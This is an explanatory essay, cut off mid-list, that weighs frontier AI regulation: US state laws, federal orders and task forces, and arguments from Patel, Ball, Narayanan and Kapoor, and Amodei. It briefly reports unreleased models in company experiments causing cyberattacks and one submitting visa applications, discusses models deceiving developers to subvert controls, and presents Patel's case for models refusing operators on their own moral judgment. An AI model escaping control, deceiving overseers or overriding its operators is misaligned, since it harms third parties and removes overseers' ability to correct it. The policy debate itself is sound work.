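# Can a free society leave frontier AI unregulated? Coordination, state power and the design of rules

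## The question and the rules that exist now

Frontier AI regulation is the set of laws and official rules that govern how companies build, test and release the most capable artificial intelligence models. People disagree about whether a free country should have such rules at all. In March 2026 Dwarkesh Patel, an American podcaster who interviews AI researchers and executives, argued that a regulator built for AI would give a future despot a ready-made tool of control. He also conceded that no government is likely to leave the most powerful technology in history unregulated, and that coordination could reduce its dangers.

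The argument appears in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (2026), an episode that followed a dispute between the US Department of War and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic had refused to let the department use its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the department had declared the company a supply chain risk. One chapter of the episode is titled "Coordination not worth the costs", so Dwarkesh Patel grants that coordination has benefits but judges that its drawbacks outweigh them. Whether he is right depends a good deal on which rules are meant, since "regulation" can mean anything from an ordinary fraud statute to a government takeover of the industry.

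### Terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models that exist at a given time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. A model at the frontier one year may be ordinary the next, but lawmakers need something they can measure. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) comparison of nine sets of frontier AI rules, shows that American bills often set their thresholds by the amount of computation used in training, and also by the cost of that computation or the developer's revenue.

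Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, but the US government now uses the word more broadly. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The order applies to the executive branch, and Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* notes that it keeps the existing statutory definition of AI for the new name. In federal documents, "Super Intelligence" therefore includes systems that are not superhuman.

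In this dispute, regulation means a binding rule that a public authority makes and can enforce. A company's promise to test its models is not regulation, even if an executive signs it at the White House.

In a coordination problem, each party would gain if all held back, but none will hold back without assurance about the others. Suppose two developers would each like to spend three more months testing a new model, provided that the other does the same. If only one waits, it loses customers to the other. Neither can verify that the other is waiting, so both release early, even though they would have preferred that both wait. A regulator could supply the missing assurance by imposing the same delay on both and checking that they comply. This is why regulation appeals to people who worry about a race, and why Patel's concession matters. Contracts, mutual inspection or an industry body might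 also provide some of that assurance.

### Degrees of intervention

The list below ranks the ways governments can intervene in AI, roughly from lightest to heaviest, by how much the state decides before anyone is harmed.

1. General law on harmful acts: courts and prosecutors deal with fraud, hacking or negligence after the fact, whatever tool the wrongdoer used.
2. Disclosure: developers must publish how they manage risks and report serious incidents.
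3. Outside audits: an independent evaluator, meaning a body outside the developer, tests the model or examines the developer's safety practices.
4. Pre-release approval, also called licensing: a developer may not release a model until an authority permits it.
5. Limits on development: the law caps how capable models may become, or how fast, until developers show that their safeguards are adequate.
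6. Prohibition: nobody may build superintelligence, or any system above some stated level.
7. State ownership: the government itself owns or builds the frontier models.

The order is rough, since a liability rule with very large damages could burden a developer more than a duty to publish a document. The list also doesn't rank laws by official discretion, which worries Patel most. Official discretion is the room a law leaves an official to decide what counts as a breach and what follows from it. A licensing law with a precise, published test could leave an official less discretion than a vaguely worded general statute.

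The phrase "no regulation" is ambiguous, because American developers are already subject to a good deal of law. A person injured by an AI product can sue its maker for negligence. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, instructs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into or damage computers. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), cites the federal statutes on identity fraud, computer fraud and wire fraud. All three are decades older than today's AI models, and prosecutors can apply them without a new offence.

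Export law reaches even further. CSIS reports that on June 12, 2026, the federal government issued an export control directive barring non-US citizens from accessing Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The directive was among the most forceful actions Washington took toward an AI company that year, and it required no AI-specific statute.

Someone who wants AI left unregulated might therefore mean that no law should single out the building and release of models, while fraud, liability and export law stay as they are. Patel's preference for law aimed at harmful uses is close to this. Or the person might instead mean that officials should not have much power over AI companies. Blocking every AI bill in the country would not achieve that, because the government issued the June directive under powers it already had.

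### The state laws

Congress has passed no statute on frontier models, although several bills are pending. The binding rules specific to these models come from three states. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) that December. Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315.

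The three laws share the same core. A developer must write a safety framework, a document that sets out the severe risks its models could pose and what it will do about them. It must keep the framework up to date and publish it, redacting commercial secrets if necessary. It must assess each model for dangerous capabilities and take measures against the risks it finds. CSIS also lists protecting model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, among the duties common to nearly all the frameworks it compared.

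The laws concern disasters and leave everyday harms to other statutes. All the American bills in the CSIS comparison cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cyberattacks, and serious crimes that an AI system commits with minimal human control. Most also cover loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' and users' intentions in ways they cannot stop. The bills define a catastrophe as more than 50 or 100 deaths, depending on the bill, or more than $1 billion in damage.

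The differences lie in reporting, in protection for employees who raise concerns, and above all in audits.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Yes; the deadline depends on severity | Yes; within 72 hours | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Outside audit | Optional; the developer discloses whether it used one | Optional; the developer discloses whether it used one | Mandatory |

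The first version of New York's RAISE required outside evaluation, but legislators removed the requirement after fierce opposition. California's legislators added one to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final text. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, went much further. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and it would have placed duties on auditors and on companies that supply computing power. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, and none of the three laws that states have since enacted contains a shutdown requirement. CSIS concludes that the heaviest proposals failed while the ones close to existing industry practice became law.

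The design of these laws is fairly reassuring for anyone who shares Patel's fear. The developer writes the framework, and the state mostly checks whether the company has published one, kept to it and reported incidents on time, so officials rarely have to decide what a safe model is. This is also a weakness for safety, because a developer can promise little and keep its promise. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, still defends the approach, arguing that compulsory transparency is the right place to start when a technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Illinois's audit requirement partly addresses the weakness by requiring a review by someone other than the developer.

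It is unclear how long the state laws will last. The Trump administration wants a federal law to override them, which is called preemption. In December 2025 the president signed an order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined possible limits on federal funds for states whose AI laws the administration considers onerous. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national framework that would override existing and future state rules. Congress had considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation in 2025 but dropped it.

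The European Union's AI Act of June 2024 covers more models and a wider range of harms than any of the American state laws. It also lets regulators individually designate smaller models that pose a systemic risk.

### The federal measures

Federal policy on frontier models is voluntary so far, though officials came close to imposing requirements. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems without human help. The White House then considered having the government review models before release. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, spoke of a process in which developers would release future models only after proving them safe. The resulting June order, Executive Order 14409, has no such requirement.

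Section 3 of the order, in the Federal Register, sets up a procedure in which several departments develop a classified set of tests for the cyber capabilities of AI models, together with a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides whether a model crosses the threshold and becomes a "covered frontier model". The departments also design a voluntary framework for developers. A company that takes part can ask whether a model still in development counts as covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to other trusted partners, and work with the government to choose those partners. The limited release to partners may come well before the public release.

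The order also provides that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This protection is weaker than it may sound, because the clause only limits how officials may read that section. It does not bind Congress, and a later president could revoke it.

Anyone with the right records can work out whether a model exceeds a limit on training computation, but outsiders cannot check the result of a classified test of cyber ability. The classified test is probably still a better guide to danger, since a small model can be good at hacking. Under the order, the NSA's designation places no duty on a developer while the framework stays voluntary. If a future government made participation compulsory, the tests and the office that applies them would already exist. Patel's worry about ready-made tools applies more to this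 arrangement than to the state laws.

Alongside the order, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, has agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

The newest federal body is the Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump announced on October 4, 2026, days after AI executives signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House. It coordinates federal AI policy and reports to the president and his chief of staff. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. According to Open Magazine, the other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office.

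The Force adopted its charter on October 15, which gave it until mid-February 2027, 120 days, to settle how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that at its first meeting the Force asked the president's science advisers to study AI risks and did not discuss any new laws or rules. Michael is to build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and similar trouble. The Force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

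On December 3 the Force met six signatories of the accord: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. They agreed to "form an internal team and hire an external auditor" by December 31, according to a White House statement quoted in the Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By the same date, they are to announce a plan for technical controls to keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then. The pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract.

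The Force's leaders have nonetheless written to AI companies in the tone of a regulator, warning that they will not tolerate late notification or "inadequate corrective action". No statute defines "inadequate" for this purpose, so a company that disagreed would have no legal standard to cite and no obvious court to turn to. It would also be arguing with officials who oversee the country's intelligence agencies, consumer protection enforcement and military research.

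## The case for regulating harmful uses and leaving the technology alone

Use-based regulation forbids harmful acts done with AI but leaves companies free to build and release models. Supporters often say it is good for innovation. Patel's case for it is more about political power, and he starts from premises that many supporters of regulation share.

### What officials could do with vague terms

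In his Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Patel accepts that developers face a coordination problem over costly safeguards, such as safety research, blocking help with bioweapons and hacking, and slowing AI systems' work on their own successors until people can follow it. He therefore understands why Anthropic wants regulation and why it has suggested that rules for the most advanced models may need to resemble those for nuclear energy or finance.

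Patel objects to the terms such a regulator would enforce, which people who work on AI risk already use: "catastrophic risk", "threats to national security" and "autonomy risk", roughly the danger that an AI system acts on its own judgment against instructions. He thinks these terms can mean whatever a government wants. In his examples, if a model tells users that the administration's tariff policy is misguided, officials can call it deceptive and block its release. If a model refuses to help with mass surveillance, they can call it a threat to national security. If a developer trains a model to refuse orders that cross a moral line, such as orders to prosecute political enemies, officials can call that an autonomy risk.

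The example about refusing orders is the hardest to dismiss, because even an honest regulator could struggle with it. Safety researchers fear a model that ignores its operators, and a model that refuses an unlawful order also ignores its operators. Patel wants AI systems to have a robust moral sense of their own. He points to the East German border guards who would not shoot in 1989, and to Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who broke protocol by not reporting a missile warning he judged to be false. Patel would let companies write different values into their models and let users choose among them. He concedes that "one person's virtue is another person's misalignment", but he considers it very dangerous for a government to settle the matter by decree.

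Patel finds a precedent in American surveillance law. The Patriot Act of 2001 let the government collect records "relevant" to an investigation, a much more familiar legal term than "autonomy risk". The National Security Agency used that word to justify collecting the phone records of the whole country, on the theory that some of them might prove useful later. A secret court approved the practice for years. Patel adds that the Pentagon threatened Anthropic with two statutes that have nothing to do with AI, and he expects a government to do worse with one written for AI.

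Careful drafting answers part of Patel's argument. The American bills that CSIS compared define a catastrophe by deaths and financial damage, and an official would have trouble fitting a remark about tariffs into a definition that requires 50 deaths. The definition offers less protection if the law lets an official block a model before release, because the official then has to predict whether the model could cause those deaths, and a dishonest official can distort a prediction more easily than a count of deaths after a disaster. Patel's argument is therefore strongest against pre-release approval and much weaker against a duty to publish a safety framework.

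### The comparison with industrialization

Patel wrote partly in reply to people who compare AI to nuclear weapons. The technology analyst Ben Thompson had argued that if a private company developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the US military, the government would have every incentive to destroy the company. Leopold Aschenbrenner had written in a 2024 memo that leaving superintelligence to a startup would be like letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb.

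Patel replies that AI is closer to industrialization, which transformed the whole economy and had thousands of applications, than to a nuclear bomb, which does one thing. By Thompson's logic, a government facing the industrial revolution could have requisitioned any factory and destroyed any manufacturer that refused its terms. When industry produced chemical weapons, aerial bombardment and eventually nuclear weapons, free societies banned or regulated those weapons instead of treating all of industry that way. Patel would likewise ban specific destructive uses of AI, such as cyberattacks, that would also be unacceptable if a human carried them out.

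This is a good argument against nationalizing AI companies but a much weaker one against the milder rules, because a state can inspect a factory without commanding it. Patel also concedes that his conclusion would change if only one company could build robot armies and superhuman hackers, so his argument depends on his expectation that many developers will compete.

There is a practical argument for the same division between uses and technology. Koonin, in a 2026 paper for the Hoover Institution, a research center at Stanford, treats regulating uses as feasible and regulating development as a different kind of project. Researchers publish what they know, anyone can buy computing power, and dozens of countries pursue frontier research, so no single country can determine which capabilities exist. This is a serious problem for a law meant to hold back AI capabilities worldwide, but less of one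 for a law with a local aim, such as preventing accidents at laboratories in California.

### Laws on the government's own use of AI

Patel's preferred rules would also bind the state. Under current American law, he notes, the Fourth Amendment does not protect data that people share with a bank, phone carrier or email provider, and the government can buy such data in bulk without a warrant. Until now agencies have lacked the staff to read it all or to watch every camera. AI removes that limit, and Patel estimates what it would cost to have a model watch every surveillance camera in the United States:

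- One frame every 10 seconds comes to 8,640 frames a day, or about 3.15 million a year, from each camera.
- At 1,000 tokens a frame (tokens are the units in which a model processes text and images), each camera produces about 3.15 billion tokens a year.
- At $0.10 per million tokens, processing one camera's images costs about $315 a year.
- For 100 million cameras the total is about $31.5 billion a year, which Patel rounds to $30 billion.

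He then assumes that the cost of a given level of AI ability falls tenfold every year, to $3 billion after one year and $300 million after two. He suggests that by 2030 it might cost less than remodeling the White House.

Every input to Patel's estimate is an assumption, though some are firmer than others. He gives no source for the number of cameras. The interval between frames and the tokens per frame depend on how closely the government wants to look, and analyzing one frame a second would multiply the bill by ten. The price is roughly what he says a decent open model costs to run. The tenfold annual decline in price is an extrapolation, and his conclusion depends mostly on it. Yet if prices fell only threefold a year, the bill would still drop from $31.5 billion in 2026 to about $390 million in 2030. The estimate also leaves out the cost of gaining access to the cameras, moving the video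 and following up on the model's output. A real program would cost more than Patel's figure, perhaps much more, but he is probably right that cost will not prevent mass surveillance for long.

He also doesn't expect AI companies to prevent it by refusing to take part. He thinks that within about a year, other vendors and open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, will match whatever the leading companies withhold. He concludes that only laws and norms against AI-powered surveillance and censorship can protect a free society, and compares them to the norm against using nuclear weapons that took hold after the Second World War.

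Others have reached similar conclusions. A Lawfare article on AI in the executive branch points out that American government has always relied on internal checks, including civil servants' partial independence from political leaders. Software that carries out every instruction would weaken that check. Clyde Wayne Crews of the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a libertarian think tank in Washington, writes that a genuine policy for aligning AI "would constrain government first", according to CEI's announcement of his report.

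A law against government misuse would face the same problem with wording that Patel sees in safety regulation. He predicts that no government will call its own conduct mass surveillance. The phone records program relied on an interpretation of a surveillance statute, which suggests that a general ban would fail. Congress would have to name particular acts, such as buying location data without a warrant, and give someone outside the executive branch the power to enforce the ban. Such a law would not conflict with safety duties for developers, so people who favor those duties could support it too.

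### Locking in bad institutions

Dean Ball distrusts early regulation even though he puts the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80 to 90 percent. Ball was the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and then joined the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. In an interview with Robert Wiblin in September 2025, he argued that "regulation invites path dependency". Once a law has created an agency and companies have adapted to it, the arrangement is hard to undo, even if it turns out to suit the technology badly.

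Ball sees several ways for an early law to go wrong. Lawmakers might concentrate on rogue AI when the greater danger is that a few companies gain too much power. They might rely on thresholds of training computation, which he expects to age poorly. AI companies might capture the agency the law creates. His main example is open-weight AI, which he thinks regulation could seriously harm. Ball worries about an AI company worth $50 trillion, a prospect he compares to South Korea, where a few dozen families own companies that produce much of the country's output. If many people could build and run capable models, no company could dominate in this way. But he also says that open models might turn out to be a terrible idea, and he thinks nobody knows enough yet to take big steps in either direction.

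Ball would still act against particular dangers in the meantime. He describes a series of imperfect checks against bioweapons. Intelligence agencies look for people who are planning attacks, and companies that make DNA to order screen their customers and the sequences they request. If the screening covers only pieces longer than 50 nucleotides, the chemical letters of DNA, an attacker can order pieces of 49 from several suppliers and join them. Surveillance for outbreaks then has to catch what the screening missed. Ball calls such measures "95% solutions". If three checks each independently missed 5 percent of attackers, only one attacker in 8,000 would get past all three. In practice more would get through, because a person skilled enough to evade one check has a better chance against the next. Ball accepts the remaining risk because he thinks guaranteeing that nobody could misuse an open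 model would take massive government intrusion into private life.

Uncertainty can also be a reason to prepare. LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, starts from the same uncertainty about what advanced systems will do, and argues that governments should preserve their options so that they can respond well in a broad range of scenarios. Waiting also creates lock-in, because companies build data centers and business models around the absence of rules and then have the money and lobbyists to defend it. In any case, Ball objects to heavy rules at the wrong time. He opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024 but supported its lighter successor, SB 53, in 2025, after a new generation of "reasoning" models impressed him.

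### What governments know and what they want

Libertarian critics doubt that governments will regulate well even if they wait. *Artificial Intelligence, Natural Ignorance*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, concludes that neither Washington nor the states have the knowledge, incentives or institutional capacity to regulate a technology that changes this quickly.

Events in 2026 gave this view some support. In June, after the government restricted access to Anthropic's Fable model, Ball wrote in *What Should Be Done*, a post in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, that the administration did not seem to know what safety standards would make it comfortable with a broad release. He knew nobody in the administration who had worked on frontier AI. Officials had recently hired a former OpenAI and Anthropic employee to run the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal testing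 body, and fired him within days.

A different administration could hire better staff, so the staffing problem alone proves little. The more serious problem is that nobody, inside government or out, quite knows what a good safety standard for frontier AI looks like, and Ball thinks we can learn that only from real use. If he is right, lawmakers shouldn't write detailed technical rules now. But the same ignorance is a reason to doubt developers who say their models are safe.

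CEI attributes bad regulation to motive as well as ignorance. Its two-part essay *Misalignment by design* argues that politicians of all parties want to control AI because it makes monitoring, classifying and managing people much cheaper. According to the essay, even politicians who campaign against data centers mostly want a say in how the centers operate. The essay treats subsidies, procurement rules and informal guidance as forms of regulation, because a government that pays for AI will try to shape it. CEI proposes relying on property rights, liability and ordinary law instead.

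CEI lists federal AI plans from Obama to Trump and infers a common purpose behind them, but it doesn't prove this, and some of the officials may simply have wanted better research. Still, the June export directive confirms CEI's point that a government can control an industry without passing any regulation, so opposing every AI bill is not enough to prevent that control.

Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, another libertarian think tank, has drawn that conclusion. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, predicts that an "FDA for AI", an agency that approves models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, would punish companies the government dislikes. He thinks the temptation would be especially strong because AI models produce speech. His fear of political abuse is much like Patel's, but he thinks the informal system of 2026 may be worse than such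 an agency. An agency set up by Congress would have to publish its reasons, hear appeals and stay within its statutory powers, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate privately to get the restrictions on its models lifted. Londoño therefore wants Congress to pass a law that covers only significant risks and clearly limits the regulators. In November, Londoño (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, again favored light-touch legislation that deals with the core concerns.

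### Resilience in place of restriction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also oppose restrictions on who may have powerful models, mainly because they think such restrictions will fail. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, their May 2026 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with nuclear weapons. Nuclear nonproliferation took treaties, inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. It worked fairly well because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no such bottleneck. The basic techniques are public, and Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that widely available models are at most a few months behind the frontier.

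A government that tried to close off access to frontier AI would have to keep adding restrictions. It would need to license releases and restrict open-weight models, and might then limit paid online access to models. Narayanan and Kapoor ask supporters of intervention where they would stop, and whether they would accept limits on researchers' movement between countries. They think supporters who can't name a limit will keep demanding more power for the government as models improve.

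Narayanan and Kapoor propose building resilience, the capacity of a system to withstand harm and adapt to it. In cybersecurity, automated tools became better than unaided humans at finding software flaws years ago, and anyone could download them. Defenders used them too and had deeper access to their own systems, and the tools became a standard part of defense. For AI, they want governments to pay for security testing at schools, hospitals, power grids and small agencies that can't defend themselves, and to reward people who report flaws. Against bioweapons, they recommend screening DNA orders and tracking dangerous materials, which would help whether or not an attacker used AI.

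They acknowledge that the earlier transition caused harm. Teenagers brought down major e-commerce sites, and government action might have reduced the damage. They also accept that testing models before release, if officials do it well, can give defenders time to prepare, and they describe transparency and auditing as common ground with people who consider AI far more dangerous. They mainly oppose any plan that depends on keeping capable models out of circulation.

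In November 2026 the two restated the position with a colleague in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), which also announced a new research organization. They describe advanced AI as transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. They favor a broad set of defenses, of which alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) is only one. They argue that resilience is the most neglected of these defenses and "must become central".

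The resilience argument is in tension with the libertarian one. Someone has to fund the hospitals' defenses, coordinate the agencies and spread warnings, and Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the federal government isn't known for doing such things well. A reader who believes that governments are too ignorant to license models may also doubt that they can protect thousands of hospitals. An incompetent resilience program would probably do less damage to liberty than an incompetent licensing agency, but it could leave people almost as exposed as they would be without a program.

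### Harm without a harmful user

Use-based regulation applies only when someone uses AI to do harm, so it does not cover a loss of control, in which no one has chosen a harmful use.

*It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) describes company experiments in summer 2026 that led to cyberattacks on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and on government websites in Australia and the United States. It cites a report that AI companies were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which experiments had gone wrong. The models involved were unreleased and still in development or testing, so a rule about how customers use AI would not have covered these events, nor would a rule that applied only at public release.

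Supporters of use-based law can answer that the developer is responsible for its own experiments. If a company's test damages somebody else's computers, the victim can sue for negligence, and CEI would want the courts to hear the case. This reply works when the victim notices the damage and can trace it, but it is weaker for the many incidents that only the developer knows about. Criminal law on hacking also generally requires intent, which may be absent when a test spreads beyond the developer's own systems.

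The American Enterprise Institute's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* relies more on companies' self-interest. It argues that developers know their own models best and have commercial and reputational reasons to police themselves, and that lawsuits add to the pressure. Its example is Mythos, which Anthropic, after its own tests and without a government order, released only to a small group of companies so that they could strengthen their defenses. This is good evidence that a developer can act responsibly when it recognizes a danger. But the summer's incidents are evidence that developers with the same incentives also miss dangers, and Patel's own account of competition explains why they might spend too little on looking for them.

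Resilience offers a better answer to part of the problem. A hospital with secure computers is safer from both criminals and runaway AI agents, because the defense doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. How much it helps against an agent depends on how capable the agent is. If the agent can find flaws faster than defenders can repair them, or can persuade the people who guard it, resilience may only delay the harm. Narayanan and Kapoor expect human institutions to keep more control than that. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, rejects their broader outlook, including the claim that people can keep AI risk down by controlling systems they have not managed to align.

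### Punishment after a catastrophe

Fines and prison sentences deter people who expect to be caught and who have something to lose. A terrorist who is willing to die has little reason to fear either. A company has something to lose, but no more than it is worth. If a developer worth $500 billion takes a risk that could cause $5 trillion of damage, a court can make it pay at most a tenth of the loss, so the developer has too little financial reason to prevent the damage. Insurance can narrow the gap only if an insurer can cover losses on that scale.

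Ball largely accepts this. He told Wiblin that one can make a good case that markets, insurance and liability will not deal efficiently with a very unlikely catastrophe, and that governments are best placed to address such risks. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that precaution also has drawbacks. Restrictions on a general-purpose tool affect every user, most of whom would never harm anyone, and nobody can be sure the feared harm would have occurred. They therefore want stronger justification for acting on predicted harm, especially where a less restrictive measure would also work. Governments can also act before the damage is done without licensing any model, by punishing attempted attacks or by requiring DNA suppliers to screen orders.

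Some critics regard dependence on existing law as a danger in itself. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, say that a government builds up regulatory debt when it handles a new technology with laws written for other industries and purposes. They adapt the term from "technical debt", which programmers use for the extra work they create for later when they patch old code instead of rebuilding it. They want Congress to create a new expert agency. Patel cites the Pentagon's use of old statutes against Anthropic as a reason not to give the government new ones. Ramzanali and Lenhart could cite the same episode in support of new law, since officials who lack a suitable statute may stretch one written for another purpose.

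Patel writes that he doesn't know how to design a regulatory system that would not tempt a government to take control of a civilization run on AI, and that he changed his mind repeatedly while working on the essay. Ball's position has changed more. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), he and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued that the law should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. By June 2026, when he was about to join OpenAI, Ball no longer thought it enough for developers to publish safety frameworks. He wanted independent experts to check whether developers followed their frameworks, and to examine how they used their most powerful models internally to build the next ones.

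## The case for binding but limited oversight

Like Ball, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei decided that published safety frameworks no longer went far enough. He explained why in a June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wants the government to be able to stop the release of a dangerous model, but only for a few specified reasons and with protection against political abuse. Amodei shares much of Patel's fear of the state. They disagree mainly about whether a law can give officials this power and keep them from misusing it.

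### Why disclosure stopped being enough

Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic already expected severe risks. Future models might help someone build a biological weapon that could threaten millions of people, or might act on their own in ways that endangered humanity. But nobody knew exactly what form these dangers would take, how to test for them or which precautions would work. A law written then could have created a lot of pointless paperwork and missed the real danger. Amodei had seen this happen with Anthropic's own voluntary safety policy. He says that when a company fixes its requirements in advance, the ones that turn out to matter little can easily take up 95 percent of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks are left out. Amending a statute is also much harder than rewriting a company policy.

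He therefore favored disclosure. If developers published their safety procedures and test results and reported serious incidents, lawmakers could see which risks were emerging and then write narrow rules. Anthropic supported the California, New York and Illinois laws for this reason.

Amodei changed his mind because of Mythos, whose ability to find software vulnerabilities he treats as proof that AI now matters strategically to whole nations. A disclosure law could make a developer publish the finding that its model can break into hospital computers, but it wouldn't give anyone the power to block the model's release. Anthropic held Mythos back by choice, and another developer might release a similar model.

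The evidence in June was uneven by Amodei's earlier standard. Mythos had demonstrated the cyber risk, but he wrote only that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from autonomous AI might not be far behind. Someone who wanted lawmakers to wait until a risk had taken shape could reasonably have asked for a binding law on cyberattacks alone. The case for covering loss of control became stronger that summer, when company experiments led to the attack on Hugging Face.

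### The comparison with aviation

Amodei compares frontier models to cars, airplanes and drugs, which are essential to a modern economy but can kill many people if badly designed. He proposes a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration, which must certify a new aircraft design before airlines can fly it. AI models would go through technical tests and audits, and the government could block or reverse the release of any that failed. Either a government agency or private organizations that the government authorizes and inspects could run the tests.

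Aviation is a useful precedent because the FAA can ground an unsafe plane without setting fares or deciding who may fly. The comparison is weaker in other ways. Engineers understand why wings fail, and investigators have learned from decades of crashes, whereas AI testers don't yet agree on what a safe result looks like. Aircraft certification also deals mainly with accidents. Someone who uses a model to build a weapon is more like a hijacker, and airports stop hijackers by screening passengers.

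The Advanced AI Framework, released with the essay (Anthropic, 2026), would require less than the comparison suggests. A developer would test its own models, publish the results and regularly engage an independent evaluator to examine the models and publish a review of its latest risk report. Risk reports would come out at least every six months, and releases would not need individual certificates, so a new model could reach the public before any outsider had assessed it.

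This is a weakness for safety, but it partly answers Patel. An official who must approve every release can punish a company by doing nothing. Under Anthropic's framework, the company could release its model unless the government acted to stop it.

### Four risks and a power to block

The proposed law would apply to a developer that trains models with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. The developer would also have to earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The framework covers four risks:

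- **Cyberattack:** a model finds and exploits software flaws on a large scale.
- **Biological weapons:** a model helps someone make a dangerous pathogen. Amodei thinks this risk may be much harder to manage than cyberattacks, because attackers have a strong advantage over defenders.
- **Loss of control**
- **Automated AI research:** AI systems do the work of building better AI, which could make the other three dangers arrive sooner.

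A power over releases may not cover automated research, which happens inside the company and may never involve a public product. Anthropic's framework would require developers to report on risks from models they use internally, but it does not specify whether an agency could order a company to stop using a model internally.

An agency could act if a developer failed to publish the required documents, or if the developer's evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or had too little time or access. It could also act if the developer's risk assessment or the outside evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe even with safeguards in place. It could then seek fines or a ban on further releases until the developer fixed the problem. In extreme cases, it could seek limits on models already in use.

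Amodei's condition is that the law include "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Among other protections, the framework makes the agency go to court, forbids it to act on its own view of the risk, and requires it to treat equally capable models alike.

These limits would stop officials from suppressing a model for criticizing tariffs, as in Patel's example, because no honest evaluator could find a catastrophe there. His example of a model that refuses to help prosecute political enemies is harder, because "loss of control" is close in meaning to "autonomy risk". The framework's rules on incident reports suggest a possible distinction. They cover a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls, whereas a model that openly refuses an order deceives nobody. Congress would need to write that distinction into the blocking power as well,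 because the framework does not define loss of control there.

Officials who can't judge a model might still control the evaluators who do. One of Anthropic's options would let the agency review evaluators' qualifications case by case, and a hostile official could use this review to reject any evaluator who cleared a company the official disliked. Developers might look for the most lenient evaluator, so Anthropic suggests assigning highly rated ones at random. The framework also lets lawmakers choose which protections to include, so Congress could adopt the power to block and leave most of the protections out.

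The leading developers disagree about whether an evaluator should have the power to block a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts Anthropic's plan with one that OpenAI had published eight days earlier, which does not give the evaluator this power.

Amodei also thinks the limits on oversight may have to loosen. The most powerful systems could, perhaps relatively soon, resemble nuclear materials more than airplanes, and would then need more aggressive rules. He doesn't want those rules yet, and waiting for evidence is sensible. But Narayanan and Kapoor ask supporters of intervention where they would stop, and Amodei names no final limit.

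### Checks on companies and on the state

Amodei worries that AI could let a small group seize power, because the group would need fewer people to carry out its orders. Soldiers might refuse an unlawful command that an automated drone army would obey. He also fears companies, citing the East India Company and American business in the Gilded Age. He writes that AI will soon be so capable that he doubts it can "safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies".

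For companies, his remedy is regulation together with more separation of power inside the firm. Anthropic's example is its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission. For the state he suggests four limits:

- Government could no longer buy data that Americans have shared with private companies and analyze it in bulk for surveillance or law enforcement.
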